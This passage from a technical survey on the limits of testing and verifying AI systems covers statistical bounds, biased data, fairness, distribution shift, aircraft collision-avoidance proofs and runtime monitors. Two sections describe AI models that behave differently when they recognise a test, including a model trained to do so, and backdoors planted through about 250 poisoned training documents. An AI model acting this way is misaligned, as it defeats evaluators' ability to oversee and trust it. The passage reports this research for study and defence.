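After t hours without failure, the odds of another t failure-free hours are therefore even. After 1,000 such hours, the probability of a further 10⁹ is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident of 10⁹ failure-free hours after such a test must have been almost as confident before it, so that confidence must come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other sources available, including proofs, the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, and concluded that none could justify such confidence in complex software.

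These calculations also apply to learned systems, because they don't depend on how a system works. How much they limit testing depends on the failure rate required. A spam filter that loses one message in a thousand may be acceptable, and a few thousand trials can establish that rate.

### Deaths per mile

Driverless cars have an easier safety target than airliners, because human driving is much more dangerous than flying. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. By the rule of three, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars meet it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

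This shows only that the cars are no worse than people. If they are 20% safer, demonstrating the difference takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. It takes so many miles because chance can easily produce a 20% difference between two death rates when deaths are few.

Fleets are now much larger than a hundred cars. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas, and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo was assessing its own product, but the result shows that a fleet can gather good evidence about events that are common enough.

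Deaths are still too rare for 56.7 million miles to show, from deaths alone, whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. At RAND's rate, people would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54% chance of recording none. Waymo also updates its software, so its record covers a series of systems. Adding up all the miles assumes that no update made the cars much worse.

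A regulator who has to approve a new system in advance has only the test miles as evidence, because fleet data comes after the cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that the cars are safe before people start using them.

### Agarwal's trilemma

The rule of three limits people who judge a system only by its behaviour. Agarwal uses two theorems to argue that all verifiers face a trilemma, in which they can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability but not all three.

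The first restates that exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for systems that can run any program. The second relies on the fact that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and it holds only for verifiers with black-box access.

That restriction undermines the claim that the two theorems are independent. If P equalled NP, a verifier that reads a ReLU network's weights could solve the usual verification problem exactly in polynomial time. It would be sound, complete and tractable, which the second theorem rules out, although Agarwal argues that this theorem would still hold in that case.

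Queries alone can also establish more than the paper suggests in its threshold example. There, a system outputs 1 if x is above θ, and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. A single query at x = 0.05 can, because the aligned system outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. The same query correctly classifies systems with any value of θ except 0.05.

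Agarwal calculates that a verifier with n queries must wrongly reject all the aligned systems in some interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. In the proof, Agarwal picks the limit for θ after the verifier's queries are fixed. But a verifier normally has the specification, so it can query right at the limit.

The paper also reports an attempt to prove that a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units outputs at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval bounds, the crudest form of bound propagation, proved this for a part covering 49% of the square but not for parts covering 64% or more. The second theorem is about queries, so it does not apply to interval bounds, which use the network's weights, although Agarwal presents the result as the gap that the theorem predicts. Interval bounds are also loose on large regions. Thirty-two units can divide a square into at most 529 pieces,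 so a complete verifier could check every piece quickly. The output may also fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

People judge most language models by black-box testing, to which the second theorem does apply. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content on OpenAI's own test prompts. Agarwal points out that this figure puts no bound on behaviour elsewhere. If OpenAI had drawn the prompts at random from real use, the results would give a statistical bound for other prompts from the same source.

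### Systems that behave alike under test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing a model on a representative sample of situations is therefore not enough to establish how it will behave in use if the model can tell that it is being tested.

In the preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this problem as a theorem. The theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of situations, that systems can respond to a cue that is more common in tests than in use, and that two systems exist that behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can show which of the two systems the testers have.

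The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, since systems that behave the same get the same scores. Whether the theorem applies to a given test and system therefore depends on whether that assumption is true of them. Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural tests can still find faults and that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge over the lava, but only half of the layouts in use do. An agent passes every test if it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails, even if it takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Testing it on more layouts with guardrails would never expose the shortcut. But if the testers drew their layouts from those in use, each would have a 50% chance of lacking guardrails, and ten layouts would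 expose the agent with a probability of 99.9%.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use is limited by how well the cue distinguishes the two. If nothing distinguishes them, the behaviour must be the same. But even a weak cue allows a large difference. If a system can tell tests from use 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, its rate of some action can differ between them by up to 14 percentage points. Such a system could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still fail up to about 14% of the time in use, so the tests do not limit its failure rate in use to one in a thousand.

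To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow its instructions perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. When the prompt only implied one, the model did not follow them reliably. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

Testers can weaken the cues, for instance by replaying recorded requests from real users. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from inside the model, which a black-box test cannot supply. Researchers would then have to show that this evidence reflects how the model behaves everywhere, which Santos-Grueiro describes as an open problem.

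## Training data that misrepresent the world

The guarantees in the previous section require engineers to draw their examples from the situations in which a system will be used. In practice, engineers usually start with existing data and set part aside for testing. If the data misrepresent the world, the test misrepresents it in the same way, so a system can score well and still fail in use.

Data can go wrong in at least five ways, and a test on data from the same source rarely reveals them:

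| Fault | Example | Does a test on data from the same source reveal it? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | A collection has few or no images taken at night | Only if it has some, and engineers score them separately | New images taken at night |
| Biased selection | A lender knows the outcome only of loans it granted | No | Granting some loans at random |
| Biased labels | A lender records some repayments as defaults | No, the test labels contain the same errors | Checking records against bank statements |
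| Contamination | Someone plants documents in the training text | Almost never | Tracing where documents came from |
| Change over time | A recession makes borrowers less likely to repay | Not in advance | Recent outcomes |

### One set of records, two explanations

Suppose a lender's records show that 600 of the 1,000 borrowers in some group repaid and 400 defaulted. The records may be correct, but they would show the same totals if 800 had repaid and the lender had recorded 200 of those repayments as defaults.

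No computation on the records can distinguish these cases, because the records are the same in both. Collecting more such records doesn't help. A program that predicts repayment for everyone is correct for 60% of the test records in both cases, but in the second case it is correct for 80% of the borrowers.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. An assumption about how the errors arise can narrow the possible explanations. If every repayment has the same 25% chance of being recorded as a default, no large subgroup can have a recorded repayment rate much above 75%, so a large subgroup with a recorded rate of 90% would rule this explanation out. It would not rule out errors that are more common in some subgroups than in others.

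Outside evidence can quickly show which explanation is right. If the second is right, 200 of the 400 recorded defaults are really repayments. An auditor who checks five randomly chosen defaults against bank statements then has a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

Biased selection causes a similar problem. Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants, and 90% of those repay. Nobody knows whether the other 30% would have repaid, so the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. A test on past borrowers cannot narrow this range, because it includes no rejected applicants. To narrow it, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it normally rejects.

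### Pedestrians that detectors miss

SMIRK's training images include no children and no dark roads, and a test on similar images cannot show how well the detector handles either.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. An overall score can hide a gap of this size. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test are children, the gap raises the overall miss rate by only one percentage point. Training data may not be the only cause, since children are smaller and take up fewer pixels.

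Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied real crashes in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022). Cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but she found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights. The figures describe whole cars, so they don't show whether the cameras, the training data or something else explains this result.

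### When a fairness constraint corrects the data

Requiring a system to be fair usually makes it less accurate on the training records, because fairness may exclude the rule that fits them best. But if the records are biased, that rule may be wrong. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) work out when a fairness constraint leads a learner to the right rule.

Their model has two groups: A, whose records are accurate, and B, whose records are biased. In each group, the best possible rule mispredicts the outcome for a share η of people. Suppose η is 20% for the lender, and the lender records half of B's repayments as defaults. Of the B applicants whom the best rule would approve, 80% repay, but only 40% are recorded as repaying. A learner that minimises errors on the records will therefore reject everyone in B.

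Blum and Stangl add a constraint, *Equal Opportunity*, which requires approving the same share of recorded repayers in both groups. The best rule satisfies this constraint because the recording errors in the model affect B's repayments at random, leaving a fair sample on record. Under the constraint, rejecting everyone in B also means rejecting everyone in A, which causes many errors if A is large.

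With enough data, the constrained learner finds the best rule for both groups if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, or if B makes up at most a third and η is below one quarter. This holds as long as the lender gets some of B's repayments right, even if some of B's records are missing.

Other corrections work in fewer cases. *Equalized Odds*, which also requires equal false-positive rates, fails when the labels are biased. Giving more weight to B's recorded repayments corrects for either missing repayments or wrong labels, but can fail when both occur.

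The theorem assumes that the two groups have the same true repayment rate and that the best rule is equally accurate for both. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and rules, provided that the best rule is fair and robust.

The assumption of equal rates supplies information that the lender's records lack. If the recorded rates are 60% and 80%, assuming that the true rates are equal attributes the whole gap to inaccurate records. Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite arrests as a case where evidence supports it, because arrest rates for some offences differ greatly between groups that commit them about equally often.

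### Fairness requirements that no system can meet

When the true rates differ, some fairness requirements contradict one another. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any system that flags people, for example as likely to default:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that defaults. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who default, and the miss rate is the share of defaulters the system doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of non-defaulters it flags.

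Suppose a system has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-defaulters flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All non-defaulters | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. A better algorithm cannot remove this difference while precision and miss rate stay at these values, because the difference follows arithmetically from them and the groups' default rates. If default rates differ, a system that catches any defaulters can have the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate in both groups only if it never flags a reliable borrower.

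This conflict led to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

A specification that demands all three kinds of equality may therefore be impossible for any useful system to meet, in which case a sound verifier will reject every candidate. The identity also holds for rates computed from biased records, so it cannot show whether a difference in base rates is real.

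### Training in one setting and use in another

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. In one kind, called *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a pedestrian looks different in a night image than in a day image, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In other cases the right answers change too. During a recession, a loan applicant is less likely to repay than one with the same salary and savings was before it.

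Covariate shift sounds like the easier case, but assuming it gives engineers very little. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from use. They examine three assumptions:

- **Similar inputs:** The inputs in training and in use have similar distributions.
- **A shared rule:** Some candidate rule makes few errors in both settings.
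- **Covariate shift:** The right answer for each input is the same in both settings.

Without either of the first two assumptions, the other two are not enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that for any learner and any amount of such data, there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, the learner's rule is wrong on at least half of the inputs in use.

For example, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each candidate rule answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and the right answer is always "no". The inputs in use are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and the right answer is always "yes". No input occurs in both settings, so covariate shift holds. The two sets of inputs are also similar, since any interval contains nearly the same share of each. But the rule that makes no errors in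 training is always wrong in use.

Engineers can obtain a guarantee if they know more. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives a bound that, leaving out a term for limited data, amounts to

error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ.

D measures how much the inputs differ between training and use. It is the largest difference between the two in how often any pair of candidate rules disagrees. λ is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any one candidate rule can achieve. Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ usually requires correct labels for some inputs from use. In the example above, λ is nearly 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

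A common remedy for covariate shift is *reweighting*, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. Ben David and colleagues prove that reweighting can help greatly or do great harm, and that the data may not show which. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold rule answers "yes" below 0.7 and "no" above, and is wrong 10% of the time. All inputs in use lie above 0.9:

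- If the right answer there is still "yes", the original rule is always wrong in use. Reweighting counts only the training examples above 0.9 and produces a rule that is always right.
- If the right answer there has changed to "no", the original rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong.

The learner sees the same data in both cases. (The survey prints "yes" for the second case as well, which contradicts the error rates it gives.)

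*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, proves that a learner may need enormous samples even under stronger assumptions. In one of its theorems, the learner has only two candidate rules, "always yes" and "always no", and one of them is perfect in use. Every input is at least half as likely in training as in use. A single labelled example from use would show which rule is right. Without one, if each input consists of 30 yes/no values, the learner needs at least 25,000 examples to be 90% sure of an error below 10%.

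So many examples are necessary because the theorem doesn't assume that similar inputs have similar answers. A training example therefore helps only if exactly the same input also appears in the sample from use, which is rare among a billion possible inputs. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) makes a related point, similar to the no-free-lunch theorem, that a learner needs some information about the setting of use because covariate shift puts no limit on the right answers for inputs that never occur in training.

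Labelled examples from the new setting are often the cheapest remedy, but nobody can collect them in advance for a future setting. A system can also cause the change itself. Großmann cites work by Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) on programs that decide where police should patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records contain 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If the program always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and officers record only what they see, every new record comes from the first district. After 100 more recorded crimes, the totals are 111 and 10. Each record may be accurate, and a test on the new records would confirm the program's predictions.

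### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Some systems fail in use because they learned a rule that works only on data like their training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks are a useful clue on test images from the same source, but they are missing in use because the classifier is supposed to help before a doctor has made a diagnosis.

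D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different failure, in which the right rule and several wrong ones do equally well on the data. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about the same on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models a developer gets.

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Even accurate early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well, so they can't show which pair is right. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and under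 5% with the second. In the pairs that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

Neural networks show the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably best on the pixelated ones.

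Two copies disagreed on 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A larger model trained on far more images was more accurate on both kinds of photograph, but its copies also varied more on the unusual ones.

The other experiments involve systems closer to use:

- **Eye disease:** Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. There were only 287 such images, though a statistical test suggested that chance alone was an unlikely explanation.
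- **Skin conditions:** Accuracy on some skin types varied between copies more than overall accuracy did. For one skin type, the differences were probably more than chance, but D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.
- **Language:** A hundred versions of the language model BERT were about equally good at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. They differed widely in how closely they associated jobs with men or women in line with US employment figures, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

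Developers can reveal such differences with *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to separate the possible rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained on 200,000 sequences of brackets. The models could learn that brackets must nest properly, or only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets must be equal. The sequence ")(" satisfies the second rule but not the first. On a test of such sequences, a model that has learned the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that has learned the counting rule scores 0%. Developers can write this kind of test only if they have thought of both rules.

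The random seed also affects what a verifier can prove. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Le and Cao then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove, for 100 images per classifier, that no small change to the image would alter the answer. The verifier succeeded for an average of 54% of the images, with a standard deviation of 29 points across classifiers.

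These are preliminary results from ten small networks of one design, and the 29-point spread was measured at the size of change where the networks differed most. Each proof concerns a single network, so the spread doesn't invalidate any of them. But a developer who retrains a network, even on the same data, cannot assume that the new one will be as easy to verify or as robust.

Choosing the network with the most proofs may not help either. Using images of the surface of Mars, Le and Cao found that the number of proofs obtained for a network on one set of 50 images sometimes poorly predicted the number on another 50. The correlation was as low as 0.31, though this estimate is uncertain because it is based on ten networks.

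If copies of one model trained with different random seeds can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may also be due to their seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a method for comparing medical-imaging models and uses simulations to calculate how much more evidence a claim of superiority then needs.

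### Planted documents

Developers train language models on text from many websites, and anyone who can publish on those sites can try to influence the models. People long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the largest over 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 250 planted documents were enough to give models of every size a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular cue. The main experiments planted a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, so they don't show that the same number would be enough for a more complex behaviour or for much larger models.

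Random inspection would almost never find so few documents. In a collection of 250 million documents, 250 planted ones make up one in a million. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1% chance of coming across one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about three million, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, and they would still have to recognise a planted document when they saw it. If the collection grew tenfold and the number of planted documents stayed the same, they would have to read ten times as many documents.

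Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal the hidden behaviour, because it appears only when a prompt contains the cue. Developers can do better by recording where each document came from and limiting who can alter their sources. Searching for unusual patterns that recur across documents may also help, but only if the attacker leaves a pattern that the search can recognise.

### What EU law asks of data sets

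Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires.

The article also requires developers to keep track of where data came from and how people labelled them, look for gaps, and examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. Measuring error rates by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, so EU law allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose.

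Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, and a developer cannot show compliance from the data alone. Whether a data set is representative depends on the population it should represent, and whether its labels are correct depends on facts outside the records. One duty addresses this problem by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The lender, for instance, would have to write down that a recorded default means an unpaid loan, and an auditor could then check that claim against bank statements.

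These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to a car's braking system, because cars have their own approval rules, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

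## Ways to obtain proofs despite the limits

No proof can make up for records that misrepresent the world. Engineers can still prove many other claims about AI systems by limiting what the system can do or which inputs the claim covers. They can also settle for a probability instead of certainty, or check each output as it appears instead of judging the system beforehand.

### Limiting what the system can do

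Some programming languages allow only programs that halt, for example by fixing each loop's number of repetitions before it begins. The Linux kernel enforces a similar rule on small programs that users load into it. Its verifier rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and stay within its permitted memory, including some harmless ones.

A language in which every program halts always leaves out some computation that halts. Suppose a programmer could write the language's interpreter in the language itself, as a program I(p, n) that runs program number p on input n. The language would then also contain a program that takes n and returns I(n, n) + 1. This program has some number q, and on input q it returns I(q, q) + 1. But I(q, q) is whatever program q returns on input q, so that value would have to equal itself plus one. This is impossible, so the interpreter cannot be written in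 the language, even though it always halts.

Limiting a controller's memory can make it possible to check everything it does. A controller with 20 bits of memory and four yes/no sensors can take about 17 million different steps, and a computer can examine them all in seconds. This can even prove that the controller eventually answers every request, because a request that it never answers would appear as a loop in which the request stays open. Each extra bit of memory doubles the work.

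Designers can also build a property into a neural network. If no weight in a ReLU network is negative, raising an input can never lower the output. If such a network computes braking urgency from closing speed, the urgency can never fall as the speed rises, whatever data the network was trained on. This guarantee survives rounding as long as the order of operations is fixed, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. However, such a network can compute only functions whose graphs never bend downwards, so urgency couldn't level off at high speed unless the designers added a cap afterwards.

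### Limiting the inputs

Engineers can leave their network unchanged and try to prove a property for a smaller region of inputs, giving up any claim about the rest. Smaller regions are usually easier because fewer units are undecided. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested whether slight changes to a network's inputs could change its advice to an aircraft. For one starting point, the proof took about four hours when each input could move by 0.1, but six seconds when each could move by 0.01.

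Limiting inputs to a bounded region also lets researchers prove properties of a network's internal parts. Researchers who study how networks work look for *circuits*, parts of a network that do a particular job, and usually compare a circuit with the whole network on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead feed the same input to the network and the circuit, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers every image close to a few chosen ones, and no others. They report that even tiny changes to an image can make the output of a circuit found by sampling stop matching the network's.

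### ACAS Xu: 45 networks that steer aircraft

The best-studied proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a table thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

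The early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

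Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to verify ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU rule while it searches for a counterexample. Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit. Often only about a tenth of the units had to be split. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three.

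Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on one:

| Property | Tests | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
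| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions (three properties) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of recorded computing time. The annual verification competition now includes 186 problems about these networks, with a total time limit of six hours.

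Only some of the counterexamples revealed faults. After refuting the second property for 35 networks, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which meant the requirement was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row did reveal a fault, because the network departed from the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

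The ten properties don't cover whether the aircraft stay apart, which depends on how they move after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the whole control loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran started from every possible near-collision, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal distance at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. If this led to a situation with the aircraft still out of the system's range, they had found a possible failure. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

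The search usually found a failure in under a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same situations. In one of these situations, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for a narrower case. If the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs never comes too close to the intruder at any of the one-second checks. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found that the original networks allowed a near-collision. Random simulation would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, no near-collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

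Bak and Tran's proof covers a finite set of rounded situations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead splits the problem into two proofs. The first uses the equations of motion to show that any controller that stays within certain limits avoids collisions forever. The second uses a neural-network verifier to show that a particular network stays within those limits. For networks that give vertical advice, this method produced proofs for some scenarios and complete lists of the regions where the networks fail for others.

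Christensen and colleagues take a different approach, called a Safety Net. They run a network on every entry of the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system looks for a stored answer first and uses the network only if there is none. With networks that were right for at least 97% of entries, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice, and over ten times smaller for vertical advice. Both advice systems were simplified, open-source versions, and the full ones have up to 10,000 times as many situations.

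Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100% correct, but this claim covers only the situations on the table's grid. An aircraft between two grid points may receive advice that nobody has checked. An earlier Safety Net covered whole regions between grid points, but only at fixed speeds and with no vertical separation. Either way, the system reproduces the table's advice, including any mistakes in it.

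### Accepting a probability

A verifier can also drop the requirement that every input be safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a random input leads to a forbidden output. The method produced bounds for ACAS Xu networks on which a branch-and-bound method always ran out of time. The bounds depend on the assumed input distribution, and some inputs may still produce forbidden outputs.

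*Randomised smoothing* gives up certainty about the guarantee itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the best-known version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn a classifier f into a new one, g, by adding random noise to many copies of an image and returning the class that f gives most often. Suppose f gives class A with probability p, greater than one half, when the noise has standard deviation σ in every colour value. Then g's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

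R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared colour changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and f gives class A for 99% of noisy copies, R is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. Among all classifiers that answer A with probability p before the shift, the probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even that classifier answers A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after the shift, which is above one half as long as d is less than R. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it works for networks of any size.

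Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate a lower limit for it with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns all 100,000 copies to class A, p is at least 0.99993 and the guarantee reaches 3.8σ. A million copies would extend it only to about 4.3σ. A larger σ also widens the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise.

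On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported correct answers for 49% of test images, guaranteed to hold under any change of size below 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using another network to remove the noise before classification. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a change of size 0.5 alters each value by only about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

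The guarantee applies to g rather than f, so a system that relies on it has to classify many noisy copies of each image it receives. This is a serious drawback for a car that must react within a fraction of a second. Some verifiers make a similar trade-off. NNV, an entry in the 2025 competition, includes a statistical method for networks too large for its other methods, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

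### Checking each output

In *runtime assurance*, a simple monitor checks each action an unverified main controller proposes before the system carries it out, and a simple fallback takes over if the action could lead to danger. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback. However, they won't know in advance how often the monitor will let the main controller act, and a cautious monitor may often overrule it unnecessarily.

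Teuber and colleagues use the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. Suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the brakes can reduce this speed by 5 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks twice a second. Braking at once takes 10 metres. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, the gap will shrink by 5.25 metres before the next check, and the car will then need 12.1 metres to brake from the higher speed. The monitor allows the acceleration only if the gap exceeds 17.35 metres, and otherwise brakes.

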